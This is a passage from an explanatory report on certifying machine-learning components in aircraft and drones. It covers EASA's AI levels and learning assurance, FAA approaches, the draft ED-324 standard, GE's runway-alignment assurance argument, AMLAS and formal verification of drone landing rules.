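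The three authors, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also describe a less obvious problem. Engineers train a network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on the less powerful hardware on an aircraft. The conversion can change the network's behaviour slightly, so results from testing the trained network may not hold exactly for the converted version.

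The components discussed here are networks whose weights stay fixed after training, so they normally give the same answer to the same picture every time. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from the European body that publishes avionics standards, is misleading about such components when it attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Randomness is less of a problem than the lack of a written reason to expect the answer to be right.

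### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose to write general guidance before approving applications. Its AI Roadmap, updated in May 2023, classifies systems by how much they leave to people. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels. At Level 0, AI gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems make some decisions while a person oversees them. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention.

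The upper three levels each have two parts. Level 1A covers better information, such as an enhanced weather radar picture, and 1B covers help with a decision, such as a suggested route. Both examples come from *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on 120magl, a website for drone pilots. Level 2A covers cooperation, and 2B covers closer collaboration. A person can still override the system at Level 3A, but not at 3B. If the delivery drone picks its own landing spot after a fault, and no remote supervisor has time to step in, it is probably a Level 3 system.

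The levels measure a system's authority rather than its danger. A Level 1 system can still cause a crash if it recommends the wrong altitude and the pilot follows it. EASA therefore considers the safety effect separately. It has said that at first it will accept learned components only at DAL C or below. Developers must train them offline on labelled examples, and can't claim a lower DAL for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

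Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. Delivery drones will create demand for earlier approvals, since they have no pilot to assist. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists spotting obstacles on a delivery pad among the uses EASA is looking at.

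### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which means planned actions to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the training process, so that the component meets its requirements, handles new inputs and tolerates small disturbances.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They split requirements into finer ones down the left side, write code at the bottom, and test each level up the right side. EASA extends the V to a W because a developer has to verify both the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. The steps below follow EASA's Concept Papers, its main guidance on machine learning, and use the drone's person detector as an invented example.

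1. Requirements: The developer states what the detector must do, how well, and in which conditions. One requirement might be to find 99.9% of people within 10 metres of the landing spot, in daylight.
2. Data management: The developer collects pictures, labels them, checks the labels and divides the pictures into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Learning process management: Before training starts, the developer chooses the type of network, the training method, the tools and the measure of performance.
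4. Training: The developer trains several versions and uses the validation pictures to choose between them.
5. Learning process verification: The chosen version faces the test pictures for the first time. The developer also checks whether noise or blur changes its answers.
6. Implementation: Engineers convert the model for the drone's own computer and document every change they make to it.
7. Inference model verification: They test the converted model on that computer, to show that the conversion has not made it worse.
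8. Data and learning verification: With a working model in hand, reviewers go back over the data and the training records to confirm that the developer handled them properly.
9. Requirements verification: The developer tests the finished component against the requirements from step 1.

EASA attaches numbered objectives to these steps. For example, objective LM-06 covers the conversion in step 6. If the developer later changes the drone's computer, the approval doesn't automatically carry over. The developer has to work out which objectives to meet again.

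Objective LM-04 is harder to meet. It calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", limits on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on those already tried. If the detector misses somebody in 50 of 10,000 test pictures of people (0.5%), standard statistical methods give an upper bound of about 0.64% on the true miss rate, with 95% confidence.

This is valid only if the test pictures are a fair random sample of what the camera will see in use. The figure is also an average. If 20 of the 10,000 pictures show someone lying down, the detector could miss 15 of those 20 and still have an overall miss rate of 0.5%. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues more generally that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a very large range of inputs.

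EASA wants evidence that the data leave no gaps in the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking each one for enough data and stable behaviour. Three conditions, such as height, brightness and the angle of the sun, with ten ranges each, produce 1,000 boxes. Ten conditions produce 10 billion, which is too many for any developer to photograph. The method also works only if someone has thought of the right conditions. If posture isn't on the list, every box can pass the check for enough data even though all the pictures show people standing up.

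### How much explanation is enough?

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Pilots and other users need operational explanations, which fall under its human-factors requirements. Developers and certifiers need technical ones, so that they can trace faults and justify the model's behaviour. They might use a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the network's output. If the drone's detector responded mainly to shadows, a heatmap could reveal the problem before the detector failed in cloudy weather. EASA also expects systems to record data so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

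EASA accepts that a network may not be fully explainable, and in that case it expects other safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out most of the networks that developers want to install. EASA's position is more workable, but each applicant still has to persuade a certifier that its explanation is sufficient.

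### From guidance to rules

EASA describes Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, which it published in March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive guidance. The Concept Papers are not law, but EASA can apply these objectives to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out its expectations for a single project.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft of formal rules for public comment. EASA says the draft responds to the requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. Those requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law, so the requirements will apply to aircraft through EASA's own rules.

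The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 in every branch of aviation. 120magl reports that applicants would place each hazard in one of five classes, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact), and estimate how likely it is. The class and likelihood together would set an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. The website suggests that an automated taxiing system might fall into class H3 and need AL3, with rigorous testing and a fallback procedure.

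EASA told Halldale that applicants would have to show that their data represent the conditions of use, keep their data sets independent of one another, and monitor performance in service. A system could not keep learning in operation. Its developer would retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process.

120magl also lists what the draft leaves out: systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn in operation, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI tools that check other work without independent human review. If catastrophic failure is the only limit on severity, the rules would allow some components at DAL B, which EASA had previously said it would not initially accept.

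Public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them by September. After it responds, a second proposal will connect the general framework to the existing rules for each branch of aviation. Until then, manufacturers can use the draft to see where EASA is heading but not to get an aircraft approved.

EASA's guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of its rules. Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from written facts and rules. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and notes that Level 3 makes possible operations where the human user is remote or absent. Reinforcement learning will be hard to fit into the W-shaped process, because the system learns by trial and error from rewards, often in a simulator. There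 are no labelled pictures to check in step 2, so the developer has to justify the simulator and the choice of rewards.

### The FAA starts from applications

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to learn from real projects before it writes general rules for AI. It held meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Applicants use the existing rules except where these clearly don't work. The roadmap favours starting with minor functions and with lower-risk settings such as drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights. It also warns against talking about AI as if it were a person, since responsibility has to stay with the designers.

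The roadmap separates "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use. The FAA will approve only learned AI at first, because an aircraft whose AI kept adapting in service would gradually stop matching the evidence about it.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics it wants applicants to measure. The wording below is simplified from Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the questions about the drone are invented.

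| Characteristic | What it covers | Question for the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement between the outputs and the expected outputs in the modelling data | How often does it match the labels on the developer's pictures? |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What does it report at night, when the drone should not be flying? |
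| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | How many people will it miss in gardens it has never seen? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How far can the drone rely on "nobody here"? |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | Does slight blur make a person disappear? |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Do the pictures include every season, surface and posture? |

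Applicants would turn the items on this list into requirements for their own system and then show that the deployed version meets them. Most of the items have a counterpart in Europe. EASA's objective LM-04 covers something close to expected error, and EASA also has objectives for robustness and complete data.

The FAA defines unintended behaviour narrowly. If the detector misses a person lying on a sunny lawn, well inside its operational design domain, that counts as an error in its intended behaviour under the FAA's definition. An applicant who looked for unintended behaviour only at night or in fog would not find this error.

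### A neural network that recommends altitudes

The FAA's approach has produced one well-documented result, a Collins Aerospace function called Recommended Cruise Level that suggests the best altitude for a flight. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. The company chose this function because it could do little harm. Pilots decide whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is only DAL D.

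Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper that described the network's design and operational design domain. It explained where the training data came from, how engineers had prepared them, and which tools and settings they had used. It also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the criteria for the function.

The FAA handled the application through its issue paper process, which it uses for novel features that its normal guidance doesn't cover. The FAA and Collins agreed on a method of compliance, meaning the evidence that would show the network satisfied the airworthiness rules. They recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for equipment. Collins got no concessions for the network being only part of a larger piece of software.

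Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a "valuable pathfinder". Cofer works for Collins, but the description is fair, because the project shows that a neural network can get through the existing process. It is less useful as a precedent for more critical functions, because the two worst mismatches between DO-178C and a neural network hardly arise at Level D. The standard requires structural coverage, and tracing from code to detailed requirements, only at Level C and above.

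The network also had an algorithm to imitate. If that algorithm could calculate the right answer for any flight, Collins could check the network on as many flights as it liked. The developers of a person detector have no such algorithm, so they have to pay people to label pictures, and the labels are sometimes wrong.

### A joint standard, still in draft

Manufacturers want to meet one set of demands instead of two. For conventional software they can, because both regulators accept DO-178C, which an international committee wrote. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE International has been working on an equivalent for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US.

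SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft of that standard. The draft's basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. On the drone, this would include the network and the code that crops and scales camera pictures. Like EASA's guidance, the draft uses learning assurance and the W-shaped process. It covers aircraft with and without crew, and air traffic systems on the ground.

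A developer still starts with an ordinary hazard analysis. If the analysis puts the learned component at DAL A or B, the developer can't use the standard, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. The standard's first issue also covers only models that are trained offline on labelled data and then frozen. It excludes security and human factors, for which the committee has set up separate groups.

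An overall performance threshold can hide failures in small groups, such as people lying down. The slides' description of safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance" is therefore too simple. Somebody has to justify the threshold and the groups of cases it applies to.

The FAA thinks the draft standard concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. EASA worries mainly about timing, because it wants to draw on the standard in its own rulemaking. It also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, address the process from end to end, and reflect practice across the industry.

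EASA was right to worry about timing. A first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the standard still unpublished on 2 October 2026. EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December, and expects supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning by mid-2027.

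Without a joint standard, a manufacturer may have to prepare evidence twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They have an interest in saying this because they work for companies that would pay that cost, but small suppliers would probably be affected most. Until there is a joint standard, Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest joint trial projects and wider use of the agreement under which the EU and the US recognise each other's approvals.

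### A list of objectives or an argument?

ED-324 is mainly a list of objectives, although it draws on two sources that rely on assurance cases: AMLAS, a method for machine learning from the University of York, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. A developer shows compliance by meeting every objective that applies at the component's assurance level. As with DO-178C, nobody has to write down why meeting these objectives would make the drone safe, so a reviewer who doubts that it would has no written argument to challenge.

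EASA's guidance is also a list, but applicants can't meet several of its items without an argument. An applicant can use records to prove that it kept its test pictures separate from its training pictures. To meet LM-04, it also has to argue that its statistical bound applies to real flights. If it can't fully explain the network, it has to argue that its other safety measures make up for this. EASA's questions for other regulators include how the evidence is "linked to the safety assessment", which an applicant can only answer by giving reasons.

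The FAA's issue papers come closer to an assurance case. Collins had to propose evidence that no standard listed and persuade the FAA that it was good enough. The six characteristics work like claims, each with its own measurements. Unless the FAA asked, an applicant could meet all six without explaining why together they establish safety. Under the Overarching Properties, a proposed alternative basis for approval, applicants would have to explain this.

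An argument that only the applicant and the regulator have read does little to help later developers. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both regulators to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect before they start collecting data.

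## What does the argument for a learned aircraft function look like?

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed argument for a learned component. It applies the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The researchers, who are from GE and were sponsored by the FAA, assumed the system was DAL A, which neither EASA's guidance nor the draft joint standard would yet allow. GE had already studied a DAL D battery monitor, but the monitor's failures were too minor to test the argument properly.

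The runway system might serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated, as happened on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. GE chose it from four candidates by scoring them against weighted criteria. Having an existing AI implementation and "publishability" each had a weight of 9, while having existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. As might be expected from these weights, the study contains a detailed argument but very little evidence to support it.

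### Three cameras and three networks

The aircraft has cameras on its nose, left wing and right wing. Each camera feeds its own neural network through an input filter designed to block pictures unlike those in the training data. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline. A flight management system uses the three pairs of estimates to calculate a correction, then sends commands to the autopilot. GE considers one version in which a person can override the autopilot (EASA's Level 2) and another in which nobody can (Level 3B).

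GE used a public dataset from Stanford University and networks that other researchers had trained on it. The pictures come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and show a single runway at Grant County International Airport from the right wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan. There are 179,327 training pictures and 26,396 test pictures, divided almost evenly among morning, afternoon, overcast and night. The simulated camera took one picture per second, so the training set covers about 50 hours on the runway. Pictures taken a second apart probably look similar, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

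Software reduces each picture to 128 numbers before passing it to a network. It first crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then shrinks the rest to 128 by 256 grey pixels. It divides this into 128 squares and replaces each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. Finally, it shifts the values so that every picture has the same average brightness. The networks' creators wanted them to be simple enough to analyse with Marabou, a tool for proving mathematical properties of neural networks.

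### What the night results mean

The researchers trained one network on each of the four conditions and a fifth, which GE uses, on all four. The table gives each network's loss, which is based on squared errors, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Tested on morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
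| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The combined network does better at night than the network trained only on night pictures, but its loss at night is still four to six times its loss in the other conditions. The training set has slightly more night pictures than pictures of any other kind, so a shortage of them can't be the reason. There may be less to see on a dark runway, or shrinking the pictures may discard too much of what is visible.

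The danger of a loss of 15.7 is hard to judge because it combines errors in distance and angle. If the measurements are in metres and degrees, and the whole loss came from distance, the typical error would be √15.7, or about 4 metres, at night and 1.7 to 1.9 metres otherwise. The real distance errors must be smaller, but the combined figure doesn't show by how much. For comparison, Boeing wanted a similar taxiing system to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). A controller can smooth out some errors by using many pictures in a row, but not if the network is consistently wrong in the same direction.

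An applicant would have to show that the system works in all foreseeable operating conditions, which surely include night. The average loss over the whole test set is about 6.4, which overstates the loss in daytime and greatly understates it at night. The applicant therefore needs a separate error limit for night and evidence that the network meets it.

Alternatively, the applicant could exclude night from the operational design domain. That would be awkward for an emergency backup, since pilots can be incapacitated at any hour. GE also requires the arguments for intent, correctness and innocuity to share the same context, so an applicant can't write requirements for landings at any hour and then show correctness only for daylight. The four conditions in the dataset also leave out rain, fog, snow and the low sun at dusk.

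### From a crash down to a picture

GE's hazard assessment follows ARP4761. For each function, it considers what happens if the function stops and what happens if it goes wrong without anyone noticing. The failure conditions form two chains:

| Level | The function stops | The function goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | Incorrect steering |
| All three camera units together | No correction data | Dangerously misleading correction data |
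| One network | The filter blocks a picture unlike the training data, so the network gives no estimate | Noise or distortion that was missing from the training data causes a wrong estimate |

GE calls the failure at the bottom of the middle column "out-of-distribution". It could happen if engineers recalibrated a camera or replaced a processor, so that pictures no longer looked like those used in training. The failure at the bottom of the right-hand column is a robustness failure, which a slightly tilted or stretched picture could cause.

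GE classes every failure condition in the two upper rows as catastrophic, which makes the filter difficult to design. A filter that is too lenient lets through pictures that the network will misread, while one that is too strict may block all three cameras at once and leave the aircraft without steering data. The delivery drone's operator could cancel a landing when the person detector was unsure, but an aircraft already rolling down a runway at speed has fewer options.

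A network can also make a mistake on an ordinary picture because its training data included nothing quite like it. GE calls this "acceptable" behaviour for a neural network, since no network is always right. GE still counts the mistake as a failure condition if it could contribute to a higher-level failure. This is sensible, because a statistically normal mistake is no less dangerous to passengers.

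Paul and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. For example, it doesn't include late estimates, which could be accurate for the picture but out of date when they reach the autopilot.

### The Overarching Properties

The FAA first presented the Overarching Properties to the public in 2016, after workshops with industry and government. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gave the official definitions. In slightly simplified form, they are:

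- **Intent:** The written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what its stakeholders want. This includes whatever the regulations and the safety assessment require.
- **Correctness:** The product does what the record specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** Any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

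The working group behind the properties also tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has them. Daw and Holloway write in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that case studies in 2018 revealed problems with this approach, so the group published the properties without criteria. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the properties alone are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance. Daw and Holloway reply that the properties are deliberately abstract, because applicants with new technology have to propose and justify their own objectives. This is reasonable but leaves each applicant with a lot of work. GE's premises are an attempt to do some of that work once, for every neural network trained on labelled data.

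### The premises

GE writes its arguments in the Friendly Argument Notation, which uses structured text instead of diagrams. Each argument has a claim, a justification and a list of premises. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a study of the battery monitor, introduced the premises, and GE adjusted them for the runway system.

The table paraphrases the 2023 premises and includes the main changes GE describes in 2026. GE doesn't prescribe particular evidence. The last column adapts GE's suggestions for the battery monitor to the runway system.

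| Premise | What must be true | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent** | | |
| A1 | The requirements cover everything the stakeholders need | Independent review against the needs of operators, regulators and the safety assessment |
| A2 | Somebody can verify each requirement | A test plan with a pass mark for each one |
| A3 | The development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples | An audit of the pictures, their labels and their origin |
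| A4 | The requirements and design deal with abnormal inputs | A review of the filter's design and the limits it applies |
| **Correctness** | | |
| B1 | Developers trained the network on the intended data | Records linking the final network to its dataset and training run |
| B2 | The qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions | Analysis of a separate set of pictures, condition by condition |
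| B3 and B4 | The component meets its requirements | Test results for the trained network, and again on the aircraft's computer |
| B5 | The component responds correctly to abnormal inputs | Tests with dirty lenses, glare and pictures that the filter should block |
| **Innocuity** | | |
| C1 | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component | Review of the assessment, including mistakes on ordinary pictures |
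| C2 | Requirements on the component, or on the systems that use its output, mitigate every failure condition | A link from each failure condition to a requirement that deals with it |

For the battery monitor, GE left out A3 and B1. It treats training data as roughly equivalent to detailed software requirements, which developers don't usually have to review at DAL D. At DAL A, both premises would apply. Simulated pictures make the audit for A3 easier because the simulator provides the aircraft's exact position, so the labels should be accurate. With real pictures, the developer would have to measure the aircraft's position separately.

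These arguments cover only the networks and their filters. The applicant would use existing standards or separate arguments for the cameras, flight management system and autopilot. The cameras' software crops and shrinks the pictures, and GE assumes that this software will be verified separately. The software must treat pictures exactly the same way in training, testing and flight, or the test results may not apply to the aircraft.

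### Would the requirements pass a review?

GE gives one example requirement at each level. The system-level requirement is that each camera unit computes the angle between the aircraft and the runway "during approach and landing phases". A reviewer checking A1 would have several objections. The requirement leaves out distance from the centreline, which the network also has to estimate. It covers the approach, when the aircraft is still in the air, but the pictures show an aircraft on the runway. It also sets no limit on the error, which is a problem for A2 as well, because nobody could say whether a loss of 15.7 at night was a pass or a fail.

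A real applicant would write many more requirements, so these gaps are not a serious criticism of the method, but they show that a reviewer can find faults in the requirements before anyone tests a network.

Another example requirement is meant to prevent robustness failures, which GE defines as failures caused by noise or distortion missing from the training data. The training data must include all "known non-adversarial" variations in the input that could affect the network's output. This leaves out variations that engineers haven't thought of, which may be the dangerous ones. The requirement also specifies the data rather than the result, so a developer could include every known kind of blur and still get a network that misreads blurred pictures. The applicant would need a second requirement that limits the network's error on such pictures. Deliberate attacks on the cameras, which the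 requirement excludes, need a security argument.

### Do the pictures represent real landings?

GE requires development and qualification to use separate data. Otherwise, developers might tune the network to the test, or reviewers might choose a test that favours the network.

In the Stanford dataset, the training and test pictures show the same simulated runway from the same simulated aircraft. A network that had learned the peculiarities of this runway would do well on the test pictures but might fail on other runways. The test results are therefore weak evidence about other runways, because a network that failed there could have produced much the same results. This evidence would score close to 0 on the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss.

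Simulation raises further doubts because the pictures may lack worn paint, tyre marks, puddles, insects on the lens and the shaking of a real landing. A larger aircraft would also carry its cameras at a different height, which changes where the centreline appears in the picture. An applicant could use simulation to cover rare conditions cheaply, but would need real pictures to show that the simulator was realistic enough.

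The design also has cameras on the nose and left wing, but the dataset has no pictures from either. The centreline would look different from there, so the published results apply to one of the three camera units at most. The applicant would have to collect more data and either retrain the network or show that it works from all three positions.

### Can three networks check one another?

The innocuity argument, the most unusual of the three, is indirect because nobody can match a network's parts to requirements. GE argues that if the safety assessment has found every failure condition (C1) and requirements mitigate all of them (C2), no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

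This step is close to the deductive ideal that Rushby recommends, but it depends heavily on C1. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove a list of failure conditions is complete for a system operating in the real world. The drone case had the same weakness in its hazard analysis.

GE's broad definition of a failure condition makes the list easier to complete, because "the network gives a wrong estimate" covers many causes. But the applicant then has to show that the aircraft can cope with almost any wrong estimate, so most of the difficulty moves to C2.

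The 2023 version of C2 relied only on requirements for the component itself. GE found that this wouldn't work for the runway system, because a single network can't detect when its answer to an ordinary picture is wrong. GE therefore added two more camera units and a requirement for the flight management system. If all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce that it can't determine the aircraft's position.

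Suppose the aircraft is exactly on the centreline. If two networks place it there and the third places it 6 metres to the left, the flight management system can ignore the third. But if two networks place it 4 metres to the left, perhaps because they make the same mistake at night, the correct network looks like the faulty one. The requirement doesn't help, because two of the networks agree.

The three units are unlikely to fail independently. Separate cameras help if dirt covers one lens or the sun shines into another, but darkness, fog and unusual runway markings affect all of them. The networks may also share weaknesses if developers train them in the same way on similar pictures, and none of GE's example requirements prevents this.

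In an invented example, if each network is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 pictures and their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong together about 3 times in a million. If instead a tenth of each network's mistakes affect all three at once, such joint errors will occur about 100 times in a million, more than 30 times as often. Daw and Holloway's account of the properties includes common causes of failure in the safety assessment, so a reviewer could reject C1 on these grounds.

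One remedy is to make the networks different. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a DAL C system with two networks that are required to have dissimilar architectures. A monitor blocks the output if the networks' outputs differ by more than a set amount. Networks with different architectures may still make the same mistakes if their training pictures have the same gaps, so different data or another type of sensor might help more. The monitor also can't identify which network is right, so it can only avoid a wrong answer by losing the function, which is also catastrophic for the runway system.

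The requirement to announce a failure has a similar problem. At Level 3B, nobody can take over. Even at Level 2, the delay could matter. An aircraft moving at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres in 10 cycles if the system makes ten estimates per second, and 300 metres if it makes one. The design lets the flight management system use other sensors, so it could perhaps fall back on satellite or radio positioning, but none of the example requirements covers this. Paul and colleagues call their use of three units a simple illustration and note that there are other ways to catch a wrong estimate.

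It is also unclear how far innocuity can be established without correctness. Daw and Holloway report that GE established innocuity for the battery monitor but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about how representative the data were. In the 2023 argument, however, innocuity follows only if the component meets its requirements, which correctness is supposed to show, so doubts about correctness should extend to innocuity.

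### What GE leaves open

Paul and colleagues list several questions for future research. Most of them concern evidence that the premises already depend on:

- **Abnormal inputs:** Engineers can define an abnormal temperature reading with upper and lower limits. It is much harder to define an abnormal picture, but the filter needs a definition, and so do A4 and B5.
- **Representative data:** B2 requires data that represent the operating conditions, but GE says researchers still need an efficient way to test this for complex conditions.
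- **Failure rates:** Engineers know roughly how often a conventional sensor fails and can use that figure in a safety calculation. GE has no equivalent for a neural network, so it can't show that catastrophic failures would be rare enough.
- **Detecting failures in use:** C2 relies on other systems to catch the network's mistakes, but it is not clear how they can do so reliably.

Researchers have made some progress on detecting failures. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates known points on a runway, such as its corners and markings. A separate calculation then works out the aircraft's position from these points. The network is probabilistic, so the aircraft could use the network's uncertainty to reject a doubtful estimate. This might help when two networks make the same mistake, but it would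 not catch mistakes they make with confidence.

GE also asks whether the arguments could make use of explanations of how a network reaches its answers, which might help with C1.

Even with the generic premises, applicants must still find a suitable strategy for each system. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev and colleagues, 2025) presents arguments for a landing guidance system, a collision avoidance system and an engine monitor. The arguments have some things in common, but each system needed different strategies. The collision avoidance network, for instance, imitates a table that engineers have already validated, so they can check it against known answers, as Collins could with its altitude network.

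The properties may still be useful for revealing what is missing. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied both EASA's guidance and the Overarching Properties to a case study of a system that detects objects around an aircraft. According to Daw and Holloway, applying the properties exposed difficulties in specifying the operational design domain and judging test coverage, which other approaches had left implicit. Daw co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

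### How AMLAS would organise the same case

The University of York's AMLAS method also produces an argument, but it is organised around the stages of development instead of three properties. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, designed it for learned components in fields such as healthcare, cars and manufacturing. It has six stages, shown here with invented examples for the runway system:

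| Stage | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Defines the component's role and the system safety requirements that apply to it | The network must help to keep the aircraft on the runway |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into requirements for performance and robustness | The distance error must stay below 1 metre, by day and by night |
| 3. Data | Specifies the data, collects them and justifies the choice | Pictures from all three cameras, on many runways |
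| 4. Learning | Trains the model and justifies its design | Reasons for reducing each picture to 128 numbers |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that its developers have not used | Separate results for each light and weather condition |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model and checks it within the system | Trials with the real cameras and flight management system |

Each stage has an argument pattern, a GSN template that the developer fills in with its own claims and evidence. The completed patterns form a safety case for the component. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, presents this as a way to build safety assurance into development.

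The two methods require much of the same evidence. Stages 1 and 2 of AMLAS largely correspond to GE's intent premises, stage 3 to A3 and B2, and stage 5 to B3 and B4. AMLAS gives developers more guidance on timing. If GE had followed it, GE would have needed an error limit before training began, and the night results would have clearly passed or failed. GE's innocuity argument focuses more on what the rest of the aircraft must do when the network is wrong.

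A developer can't use AMLAS to determine whether the three networks are independent, because that depends on the whole system. York has separate guidance for this, called SACE, which has eight stages and covers an autonomous system in its environment. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, a developer can use the component's AMLAS safety case as part of the larger SACE one.

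AMLAS has had less direct use in aviation than in some other fields. Silicon Republic reported early users in healthcare and transport, and named NHS Digital, the British Standards Institution and Human Factors Everywhere, none of which makes aircraft. Its main route into aviation so far is the draft joint standard, ED-324. A manufacturer using the full method would still have to persuade its regulator to accept the resulting safety case.

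## How can behaviour that cannot be tested exhaustively be certified?

GE's runway network only turns a picture into two numbers. An autonomous aircraft also has to decide what to do next, in far more situations than anyone could test. Engineers can prove that its decision rules have certain properties, design the aircraft so that a bad decision does little harm, or keep measuring its behaviour in service and revise the assurance case when the results get worse.

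### Proving properties of decisions

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system always has a stated property. In model checking, a common form, a computer checks every state the model can reach. This is impractical for a whole aircraft and its surroundings, so researchers separate the component that makes decisions from those that handle sensing and steering. The decision component can be a short list of rules, which a computer can check completely.

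In an invented example, the delivery drone follows three rules after a fault:

1. Search for clear ground.
2. Descend if the person detector reports that the ground is clear.
3. Descend if the battery falls below its reserve.

The operator wants to prove that whenever the detector reports a person below, the drone's next command is not to descend. In temporal logic, this is:

G (person → X ¬descend)

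G means "always", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". The model has only 36 states (2 × 2 × 3 × 3): a fault is present or absent, the battery is sufficient or low, the detector's output is "clear", "person" or "unsure", and the drone is cruising, searching or descending.

A model checker would soon find that the property is false. If the battery is low when the detector reports a person, rule 3 sends the drone down anyway. The tool would give a counterexample, the sequence of events that leads to the failure. Testers could easily miss this failure because it requires a fault, a low battery and a person at the same time.

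Giving the detector's report priority over rule 3 makes the property hold, but the drone may then hover above a crowd until its battery runs out and it falls. If there is no clear ground within reach, no set of rules can both keep the drone from descending towards people and land it before the battery is empty. A model can reveal this conflict before a crash occurs. The operator then has to change something other than the rules, perhaps by choosing routes that always have an empty landing site in range.

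The proof is limited because it concerns the detector's reports rather than the people themselves. If the detector misses somebody lying on a lawn, the drone can land on them without violating the property. The proof therefore supports a claim about the decision rules, but the operator still needs separate evidence about the detector.

### From a proof to an assurance case

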